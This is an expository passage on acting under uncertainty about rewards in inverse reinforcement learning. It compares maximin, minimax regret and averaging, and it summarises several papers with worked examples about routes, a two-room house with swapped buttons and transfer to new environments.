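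Maximin picks the bottom route over the expert's top route, because the bottom route guarantees 90 and the top one only 70. Averaging with equal weights also picks the bottom route, by 90 to 85. If the expert's route is the default, the default rule keeps it, since switching to the bottom route would lose 10 under the first reward. Apprenticeship learning, an older method that looks for a policy at least as good as the expert's under every basic reward, also keeps the top route. Minimax regret takes the top route a third of the time and the bottom route otherwise, which limits the loss relative to the best route to 6.7. Always taking the top route could lose 20, and always taking the bottom one could lose 10.

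The answers also depend on ε. If q is the weight on the first reward, the top route is worth 70 + 30q, and the expert falls short by 20 − 30q when q is below 2/3. A smaller ε therefore excludes the low values of q. In the table, the averaging rule weights every remaining q equally.

| ε | Remaining q | Default rule | Maximin | Minimax regret | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 to 1 | Top | Bottom | Top a third of the time | Bottom |
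| 10 | 1/3 to 1 | Top | Bottom | Top half the time | Tie |
| 0 | 2/3 to 1 | Top | Tie | Top | Top |

The default rule depends on having a good default policy, even though it looks like the safest choice. When rewards are unrestricted, policies with different occupancy measures cannot be ranked for any positive ε, so the rule always keeps the default, even if it is a bad one.

### Rescaling and shifting the rewards

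Multiplying every reward in the set by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the policy that any of the four rules chooses. But behaviour does not determine the zero and scale of each candidate reward, and changing these for individual rewards can change the decision.

| Rule | Adding a different constant to each reward | Multiplying each reward by a different positive number |
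|---|---|---|
| Default rule | No effect | No effect |
| Maximin | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| Minimax regret | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Averaging with fixed weights | No effect | Can change the choice |

Adding a constant to every policy's value under one reward does not change the default rule's choice, because that rule compares policies under one reward at a time. Maximin compares values across rewards, so its choice can change. Suppose we subtract 40 from both routes under the first reward. The top route now earns 60 or 70 and the bottom one 50 or 90, so maximin switches to the top. The expert's shortfall is unchanged, so the shifted reward explains the behaviour equally well. In a fixed environment, potential shaping can change the maximin choice in the same way.

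Adding a constant to a reward leaves regrets unchanged and raises every policy's average equally, but rescaling a reward can change which policy is chosen. If we multiply the first reward by 10, the bottom route's largest regret rises from 10 to 100 while the top route's stays at 20. The minimax-regret policy now takes the top route five times out of six, and the top route has the higher average, 535 to 495. The data cannot rule out the larger version, because the expert is optimal under the first reward at any scale.

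Maximin therefore makes sense only if each reward has a meaningful zero point. One remedy is to subtract the demonstrator's value from each policy's value, which cancels any constant added to the reward.

### Computing a maximin policy

Huang and colleagues developed an early algorithm for acting on a set of rewards. They assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of known features, such as the type of terrain, with weights between −1 and 1. A policy's feature vector μ is the discounted sum of the features it encounters, and its value under weights w is μ·w. They define the consistent reward polytope as the set of weights under which the expert's value is within ε of the best policy's.

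The maximin policy solves a linear programme. It maximises a number z, the guaranteed value, subject to two conditions:

- z ≤ μ·w for every w in the polytope, and
- μ is the feature vector of some policy.

There are too many constraints to handle one by one, because there are infinitely many weights and even the corners of the polytope may be too numerous to list. The algorithm instead uses a separation procedure, which takes a proposed point and either accepts it or returns a constraint that the point violates. Building this procedure requires only a solver, a program that finds the best policy for a single given reward.

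1. To test some weights, run the solver on them. If the best policy beats the expert by more than ε, reject the weights and return the constraint that this policy may not beat the expert by more than ε.
2. To test a proposed μ and z, check that some policy has the feature vector μ, which again takes only calls to the solver. Then find the consistent weights that make μ·w lowest. If z is above that value, reject the pair and return the constraint that z may not exceed μ·w for those weights.
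3. Use each returned constraint to shrink a region that must contain the answer, and repeat. This is the ellipsoid method.

In the two-route example with ε = 10, suppose the procedure tests the second reward. The solver returns the bottom route, which scores 20 more than the expert, so the procedure rejects the reward. It also returns the constraint that the bottom route may not outscore the expert by more than 10, which excludes every q below 1/3 at once.

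The algorithm runs in polynomial time if it uses an exact solver that does. It outputs a feature vector, which the learner turns into a policy by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities, among policies the solver returned during the run. Kim and colleagues' linear programme for the same kind of set needs a variable for every state, whereas Huang and colleagues' method only calls the solver, which may itself learn by trial and error.

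The ellipsoid method is slow in practice, so Huang and colleagues also treat the problem as a repeated game. In each round, the learner picks the best policy for the sum of an adversary's past rewards, and the adversary picks the consistent reward that is worst for the learner's past policies. Both add random noise to the sums. The final policy is drawn at random from the learner's policies across all rounds. After T rounds, its guarantee is, with high probability, within a constant divided by √T of the best possible, so halving this error bound takes four times as many rounds.

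The experiments used grids where each square has a type of terrain. The expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types, and the learner then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid in which a fifth of the squares had a type the expert had never encountered. With ε at 0.5, the maximin policy avoided the new terrain completely and otherwise favoured the same types as the expert. A baseline policy that assigned the new terrain a random reward often crossed it. When 10 per cent of moves went in a random direction, the maximin policy kept its distance from the new terrain but sometimes landed on it.

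The demonstration contains no information about the fifth terrain, so the learner acts on the worst weight that the observer allowed. It would avoid the terrain even if it were harmless grass. The experiment measured which terrain each policy crossed, not how much reward it earned, so it confirms that the policy is cautious but doesn't show whether caution increases reward.

More evidence can make the policy less cautious. In another experiment, a cart had to balance a pole on a track with two marked zones, whose rewards the learner did not know. One expert had practised with only the left zone, which carried a penalty, and another with only the right zone, which carried a bonus. A learner that saw only the first expert avoided both zones, but after also seeing the second, it moved into the right zone. The method intersects the two experts' constraints because it assumes that both share the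 same weights.

### Exact optimality leads back to imitation

If ε = 0 and the environment is unchanged, a cautious learner can copy the demonstrator, because the feasible set by definition contains only rewards under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal.

The demonstrator's policy has zero regret under every reward in the set, and regret is never negative, so copying it is an optimal choice under minimax regret. Copying is also optimal under maximin. No other policy does better under the reward where the demonstrator does worst, so no other policy has a higher worst-case value. The same holds for averaging, because the demonstrator's value is at least as high as any other policy's under every reward being averaged.

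Both rules permit the demonstrator's policy, but they differ in which other policies they permit. Minimax regret excludes every other policy if some reward in the set makes the demonstrator's policy the only best one, while maximin may exclude none. For example, in the last row of the two-route table, both routes and any mixture of them guarantee 90, so maximin permits them all.

In this case, the set of rewards adds nothing to a recording of the behaviour, and a learner who picks one reward from the set may do worse than one who copies the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a learner who picks a constant reward could follow any policy, including one that earns nothing while the demonstrator earns the maximum at every step.

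The imitation result resembles Bernheim and Rangel's Observation 1, that no available option is better under P* than one the person chose within the welfare-relevant domain. But Observation 1 holds even when choices conflict, because it follows from how P* defines an improvement. The imitation result depends on assuming that the demonstrator is optimal, and it no longer holds once ε is positive. In the two-route example with ε = 25, maximin selects the route the expert rejected.

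Even then, the policy that minimizes maximum regret has regret of at most ε under every reward in the set, because the demonstrator's policy meets that bound and can always be copied. Maximin has no such guarantee. Suppose the bottom route earned only 71 under both rewards and ε were 1. Maximin would switch to it, gaining 1 if the second reward is the true one and losing 29 if the first is. Minimax regret would take the top route on 29 trips out of 30.

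### The centre of the set

Most reward-learning methods pick one reward from the set and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the output whose worst-case loss over the set is smallest. If the output is a policy and the loss is how far its return falls short of the best achievable return, this is minimax regret.

Sometimes the output has to be a reward, for instance because nobody knows yet how the reward will be used. The robust choice is then the Chebyshev centre of the set, the point that minimises the greatest distance to any member of the set. If the set is a disc, this point is its centre.

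The centre can lie outside the set. Suppose there are three actions and two candidate rewards, (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), and measure distance by how much a learner loses by planning with one reward when another is true. A learner who adopts either candidate loses 1 if the other is true. Adopting a reward that makes only the third action best limits the loss to 0.5. No weighted average of the candidates does this. With weight q on the first candidate, the first two actions are worth q and 1 − q, and one of these is always at least 0.5, the value of the third action. A learner who searches only among the rewards that fit the data will therefore miss the safest one.

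If the loss is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, choosing the centre can at best halve the worst-case error. The loss from planning with the wrong reward does not have both properties, and the gain can be far larger. In the imitation case, choosing a reward that makes only the demonstrator's policy optimal reduces the worst-case loss from the maximum to zero.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the approach with a simulated person, Alice, who values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The items lie along a three-lane road, and the learner has to estimate how much more Alice would get from always steering right than from always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The learner sees one demonstration and five comparisons, and across the rewards consistent with this data, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02.

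Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. A learner who used an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The interval includes zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which way of steering Alice prefers, and reporting only the midpoint would hide that.

The smallest achievable worst-case loss also indicates whether the data are good enough for the purpose. If this loss is too high, the observer can collect more feedback or assume a stricter behaviour model. A stricter model never raises the calculated loss, but a wrong one adds an error that the calculation does not include.

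### The average of the set

Minimax regret is often hard to compute. Regret is a convex function of the reward, and finding the highest point of a convex function can mean checking a great many corners. Averaging is much easier. A policy's average regret is

the average of the best achievable values − (the average reward)·d,

and only the last term depends on the policy. Minimising average regret therefore means planning with a single reward, the average of the set, or its centroid.

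Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, found simple formulas for this average. For an optimal demonstrator who never randomises, and after rescaling, it is

- 1 for the action the demonstrator takes in a state they visit,
- 0 for every other action there, and
- 1/n for each of the n actions in a state they never visit.

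The general formula for feasible rewards explains why. If the set is symmetric in the state values V, positive and negative values cancel in the average. The penalties A don't cancel, because none of them is negative. If they all have the same range, they average to the same number, so the average reward is a fixed penalty for departing from what the demonstrator does. In the house example, this is the reward of someone who dislikes breaking a routine, so moving back and forth ranks above staying in the hall.

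The set has to be bounded before anyone can average over it. Earlier work gave equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies before any data arrive. In one environment with two states and four deterministic policies, and with γ close to 1, one of the four is optimal for only a sixth of these rewards instead of a quarter. Lazzati and Metelli therefore bound the values and the penalties so that each deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share of the rewards.

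Weighting the rewards equally is still an assumption. A commuter may avoid walking because it is slightly slow and cycling because it terrifies them, but the average reward penalises both equally. Lazzati and Metelli use this distribution as a compromise between relying on one arbitrary reward and guarding against the worst one, and do not claim that real rewards follow it.

If the demonstrator's choices are noisy, the average reward for an action is either the log probability that the demonstrator takes it or that value minus the log probability of the most common action, depending on the noise model. Under these models, all feasible rewards rank policies identically in the original environment, so planning with the average yields the best policy rather than reproducing the demonstrator's noise.

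Learning the average also takes little data. If the demonstrator is optimal, the log only has to include every state they visit. If there are 20 such states and each appears in at least a tenth of the recordings, 60 recordings are enough to get the average exactly right with 95 per cent probability, provided each recording is long enough.

Lazzati and Metelli simulated the method on a 10 × 10 grid, then reversed the effects of the arrow actions. The resulting policies repeated the demonstrator's actions in visited states as far as they could. They closely resembled policies built to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure, except that they treated all visited states as equally important. The simulations compared behaviour without scoring it against a true reward, so they do not show whether the demonstrator would be pleased with the result.

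### Adding probabilities

A tiny chance of disaster barely affects an average, but it can decide a maximin choice on its own. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that the right balance depends on the task. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, while a robot vacuum cleaner has less to fear from an unfamiliar floor pattern. Their method, BROIL, maximises

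λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × (average of the worst outcomes),

where the worst outcomes might be the lowest 5 per cent and λ is between 0 and 1. The second average is called conditional value at risk. Setting λ to 1 gives the averaging rule, and lowering it moves the policy towards maximin.

Suppose the first reward in the two-route example has a 95 per cent probability and the second 5 per cent. The top route then averages 98.5 overall and 70 in its worst 5 per cent of cases. The bottom route gives 90 on both measures. The top route scores higher if λ is above 0.70.

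To assign these probabilities, BROIL needs a prior, which is the probability of each reward before the demonstration. To learn from the demonstration, it also needs a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour under each reward. The likelihood is a behaviour model, and Brown and colleagues use the noisy-choice model. An observer who knows only ε can identify the possible rewards but cannot say that one explains the behaviour better than another.

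Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a grid of white and red squares. A single demonstration stayed on the white squares, which left the penalty for the red ones uncertain. They drew 2,000 rewards from the resulting distribution and compared BROIL with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and with LPAL, an earlier maximin method. Relative to the demonstrator, BROIL did better than either method on average value and on the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. LPAL avoided the red squares but put so much weight on matching the demonstration that it did not always reach the exit quickly.

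The comparison favours BROIL because Brown and colleagues scored every method on the 2,000 rewards that BROIL had optimised for. It shows that a learner with good probabilities should use them, but not what happens when the noise model behind those probabilities is wrong.

BROIL's linear programme also requires a list of states and known transitions. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) adapts BROIL to continuous movement by improving the policy in small steps. The method scores each trial run under all the sampled rewards, so the extra caution requires more computation but no extra trials.

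The level of noise assumed in the demonstrator's choices can affect whether the learner copies all of them. In the grid of white and red squares, one version of BROIL departed from the demonstration in one state because its model allowed for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. When Brown and colleagues assumed a more reliable demonstrator, the same version copied every action.

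## Why caution is hardest in a new environment

When a learner acts in the same environment as an optimal demonstrator, it can copy the demonstrator, and the set of feasible rewards adds nothing. Inferring rewards can offer more than imitation only when the learner acts in a different environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a car that will drive on city streets. The track is the source environment, where the observer watches the behaviour, and the city is the target environment, where the learner must act. Rewards that fit the behaviour in the source may make different behaviour optimal in the target.

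Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who walks from A to B, either because they like B or because they dislike A. The difference doesn't matter while A and B are the only places to go, but if a third place opens, someone who dislikes A may be just as happy there as at B.

### A house with two buttons swapped

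In the two-state house, the person starts in the hall, moves to the kitchen and stays there. Suppose they do this by pressing buttons labelled "stay" and "move". In the target environment, the effects of the hall buttons are swapped, so "stay" takes the person to the kitchen and "move" leaves them in the hall. The kitchen buttons work as before.

Two of the rewards that fit the original behaviour are:

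| | Hall, "stay" | Hall, "move" | Kitchen, "stay" | Kitchen, "move" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under reward 1, the person dislikes breaking a routine. Under reward 2, they like staying in the kitchen. With γ at 0.5, the plain discounted totals in the target are:

| Behaviour in the target | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Press "move" forever and remain in the hall | 0 | 0 |
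| Press "stay" once, then remain in the kitchen | −1 | 1 |

Reward 1 favours "move" and reward 2 favours "stay". A learner using maximin, which maximises the worst-case value, presses the familiar button, "move", because that guarantees a value of 0. This leaves the person in the hall, and the learner has a regret of 1 if reward 2 is the true one. The learner also presses "move" if it plans with the average reward that Lazzati and Metelli derived for an optimal demonstrator, since that reward favours repeating the demonstrator's actions.

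Minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall, randomises. Let p be the probability of pressing "stay" each time the learner is in the hall, and let D be the average discount on the day it first does so. With probability p that day is today, and otherwise the learner faces the same situation tomorrow at half the weight, so

D = p + (1 − p) × 0.5 × D, which gives D = 2p/(1 + p).

The learner's total is −D under reward 1 and D under reward 2, so its regrets are D and 1 − D. The larger regret is smallest when D is 1/2, which means p is 1/3. Minimax regret therefore keeps the regret to at most 1/2 under either reward.

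### Why the candidates come apart

Potential shaping, which adds V(s) − γ·E[V(next state)] to a reward, leaves the comparison between policies unchanged only if the expectation uses the right transitions. If the learner takes the shaped reward to a target with different transitions, each action keeps a leftover bonus of

γ × (expected V of the next state in the target − expected V of the next state in the source).

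Suppose V is 0 for the hall and 2 for the kitchen. Adding this shaping to reward 1 gives reward 3, which is −1 for either button in the hall and 1 for either button in the kitchen. Reward 1 depends on the button and reward 3 on the room, yet in the original house they give every policy the same value. In the target, the leftover bonus is 1 for "stay" and −1 for "move", which makes "stay" the better button under reward 3.

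The standard model of noisy choice doesn't help the observer tell the two rewards apart. With the noise parameter at 1, a person with either reward presses "move" in the original hall 73 per cent of the time, and "stay" in the kitchen equally often. The observer can rank every policy in the original house but still doesn't know which button to press in the new one.

The unanimity ranking also weakens. In the original house, the demonstrator's policy is at least as good as the two other basic policies under every feasible reward. In the target environment, the basic policies are staying in the hall, going to the kitchen and staying there, and going back and forth. Unanimity over the feasible set does not rank any two of these policies.

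Some comparisons still hold after the swap, and they follow from the two inequalities that define the feasible set. The swap doesn't affect someone who presses each hall button with equal probability. For that person, staying in the kitchen is at least as good as leaving it under every feasible reward, in both houses. But this comparison isn't enough to guide a learner that can choose its hall button.

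### Without a limit on reward size

If the demonstrator is optimal and rewards can be any size, multiplying a feasible reward by 10 gives another feasible reward, under which the learner's regret is ten times as large. A policy's worst-case regret is therefore either zero or unbounded. Minimax regret is then useful only if some policy is optimal in the target under every feasible reward. The swapped house has no such policy, because if we multiply rewards 1 and 2 by k, every policy has a regret of at least k/2 under one of them.

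Lazzati and Metelli prove, with a different example, that this can happen. Their demonstrator always takes the first of three actions. Under one feasible reward, repeating that action in the target earns nothing, while another action leads to a state that earns k at every later step. Under a second feasible reward, the first action earns k each time, and always taking the second earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner loses 9k by always taking the first action if the first reward is true, and 10k by always taking the second if the second reward is true. Policies that mix the actions also lose an amount proportional to k. Since k can be arbitrarily large, every policy has unbounded worst-case regret, and minimax regret cannot rank them.

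This is not true of every target, but where it is, the observer has to limit the rewards somehow, and the choice of limit affects what the learner does. For rewards 1 and 2 in the swapped house, the probability of pressing "stay" each time in the hall is:

| Scale of the two rewards | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 0 | 1/3 |
| Reward 2 multiplied by 10 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Non-negative and summing to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

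The last row uses the normalisation that Kim and colleagues adopted for their error bounds. This normalisation adds 1 to every entry of reward 1, then halves the result, and leaves reward 2 unchanged. The behaviour in the source fits all three rows equally well.

Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 is no more neutral. That set includes the reward that is −1 everywhere, so every policy has the same worst value and maximin ranks them all equally. Lazzati and Metelli chose their bounds so that all deterministic policies are treated equally in the source environment, but even those bounds may not do so in another environment.

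Hao and colleagues make the dependence explicit. They assume noisy choice and fix the reward's average in each state under a chosen policy before defining the reward to transfer. In the house, setting the demonstrated action's reward to 0 in both rooms gives reward 1, while setting it to −1 in the hall and 1 in the kitchen gives reward 3. Once the observer has chosen these values, they can estimate the best target policy and limit the effect of errors in the source data, but their method does not test whether the values are right.

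The observer can also restrict the form of the reward. If the reward depends only on the room, the original behaviour implies that the kitchen is at least as good as the hall, so going to the kitchen and staying there is optimal in the target under every remaining reward. Shehab and colleagues use similar restrictions, looking for a reward that changes as rarely as possible over time or combines as few features as possible. Such assumptions can resolve the ambiguity, but they would produce the wrong policy for a person who does care about the buttons.

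### Watching the same person in two environments

A better way to tell whether the person values buttons or rooms is to watch them in the swapped house. In the hall, they still press "move" 73 per cent of the time under reward 1, but now press "stay" equally often under reward 3.

If the noisy-choice model is right and the observer knows the noise level, the two houses together determine the whole reward up to an added constant. In each house, the observer knows the reward except for the shaping term, which depends on one unknown number per room. The two descriptions of the reward must agree on all four rewards. The only way to change the unknown numbers and keep this agreement is to add the same constant to every reward, which does not affect the best policy in any environment.

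In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) credit Cao and colleagues, among others, with the general result that behaviour in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity. Two environments are sufficiently different if any change to the reward, other than adding a constant, would change behaviour in at least one of them. A second house that differs only in its wallpaper would not qualify, because its transitions are the same.

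The noise assumption is essential because the frequencies of the person's actions measure how much they prefer one action to another. If the person is strictly optimal and goes to the kitchen in both houses, the observer learns only inequalities between the values of actions. These rule out reward 1 but not rewards 2 and 3, which have different optimal actions if someone then swaps the kitchen buttons. Under reward 2 it is optimal to press the kitchen's "stay" button, even though it now leads to the hall, while under reward 3 it is optimal to press whichever button keeps the person in the kitchen.

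The method also assumes that the person has the same reward in both places and understands how each one works. If they press "move" in the swapped house because they haven't noticed the change, the observer will wrongly conclude that they care about the button.

### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations are hard to collect, so a learner should ask for them where they are most informative. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose an environment from a fixed list before each demonstration. The expert follows the noisy-choice model with a known noise level. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the size of the weights is limited.

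An environment is informative about some part of the reward if changing that part would noticeably change the expert's behaviour. In a warm-up stage, the learner cycles through the list of environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add most to what it already knows. After the warm-up, the learner's largest shortfall across the list is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors and under some limits on how the demonstrations are grouped. This rate does not depend on the length of the list.

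A target outside the list may have an additional error that no number of demonstrations can remove, caused by parts of the reward that matter in the target but don't affect behaviour in any listed environment. If the assumed noise level is wrong, it adds a further error proportional to how far the expert falls short under the assumed model.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations, either from ten environments or from only one of them. The table gives the largest shortfall, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments. The ten environments all differ strongly from one another in the first column of results, while some are much more alike than others in the second.

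| Learner | All very different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Infers a reward, chooses environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Infers a reward, chooses environments after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Infers a reward, takes the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infers a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copies behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With only one environment, inferring a reward did worse than copying. Most of the improvement in the first column came from seeing several environments, and choosing among them added little. Choosing mattered more when some environments were nearly redundant. The learner without a warm-up did best, although the guarantee does not cover it.

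The advantage was larger in a set of 100 random mazes with three possible goals. A learner that chose its mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that none of the squares they can reach is better than the others. Demonstrations of failure can be useful if the expert behaves as the model assumes, as these simulated experts did.

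Other people can also be part of the environment. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers and poachers. If the rangers always patrol the north, poachers may go south to avoid the patrol or because there are more animals there. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no amount of data on responses to a single leader policy is enough to find a nearly optimal policy. If the leader varies its policy to learn about the follower, its shortfall from the best policy can shrink in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of interactions. This result again requires that the follower choose noisily, with a known noise level.

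### Teaching across several environments

A teacher who already knows the reward can choose the environments for the learner. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that one environment may not be enough even with unlimited feedback, which can include demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, corrections, and emergency stops.

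Suppose a robot's reward depends on distance and stairs. In the first building, every route climbs exactly one flight, so changing the weight on stairs adds the same amount to every route's reward and cannot affect how the routes compare. In a second building where only some routes have stairs, the same change may alter which route is best. The general proof uses a change to the reward that affects no comparison in the first environment, and makes it large enough to reverse one in the second.

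Larian and colleagues' algorithm, HSCOT, lists the constraints that feedback could place on the reward across all the training environments. It picks environments that together cover the list, then picks the feedback within them. The experiments used two kinds of grid, one with lava to avoid. For each kind, the researchers generated 50 environments with the same reward and held back 10 for testing.

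On the held-back environments, policies taught by HSCOT had zero regret in the plain grid and almost none in the lava grid, whichever type of feedback the teacher used. Spreading the same amount of feedback at random left more regret in every case. When teaching by demonstration, HSCOT used an average of 4.3 environments in the plain grid and 5.5 in the lava grid, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for random teaching. It used the most environments when teaching by emergency stops in the lava grid, 12.0 compared with 15.0 for random teaching.

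These results assume a perfectly rational teacher who knows the true reward and how every training environment works, and the test environments came from the same generator as the training ones. The experiments therefore show that a few well-chosen environments can contain enough information for similar ones, but not that a learner who doesn't know the reward could choose those few. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

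### Options that nobody has offered

Choice-based welfare analysis has the same difficulty with new options. P* gives no guidance about two options that nobody has offered together, unless the evaluator can predict what the person would choose.

Bernheim and Rangel accept this. They give preferences and utility functions no direct role in judging welfare, but consider them useful for predicting choices "where direct observations are absent". They concede that an evaluator may find no best option in an unobserved set without learning the person's choice or extrapolating it from a reliable model. This can happen when choices between pairs are circular, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A.

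Such a model only has to predict a person's choices, which is a weaker requirement than identifying their true reward. That does not help in the swapped house, where rewards 1 and 3 predict different choices. An economist who has seen only the original house has no more evidence than a machine about which prediction is right. Even with a correct prediction, the economist would have to decide whether to exclude a choice made by someone who hadn't noticed the swap.

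A modest model of what someone values is sometimes enough to bound the value of an option they have never had. Suppose a commuter takes a 30-minute bus that costs 2 instead of a 15-minute taxi that costs 10, and the city is planning a tram. If the commuter cares only about time and price and values every minute saved equally, choosing the bus implies that a minute is worth at most 8/15, or about 0.53, to them. That limits how much any time saved by the tram could be worth.

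| Planned tram | Extra cost over the bus | Minutes saved | Value per minute needed to prefer the tram | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes, price 5 | 3 | 5 | More than 0.60 | The bus is better |
| 20 minutes, price 4 | 2 | 10 | More than 0.20 | Unresolved |

The first conclusion holds for every value of time that fits the commuter's choice, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the exact value. But it depends on every minute being worth the same. If saving the first five minutes lets the commuter catch a connecting train, those minutes might be worth 4 and the next ten only 2. The taxi would still not be worth the extra 8, but the 25-minute tram would be worth the extra 3.
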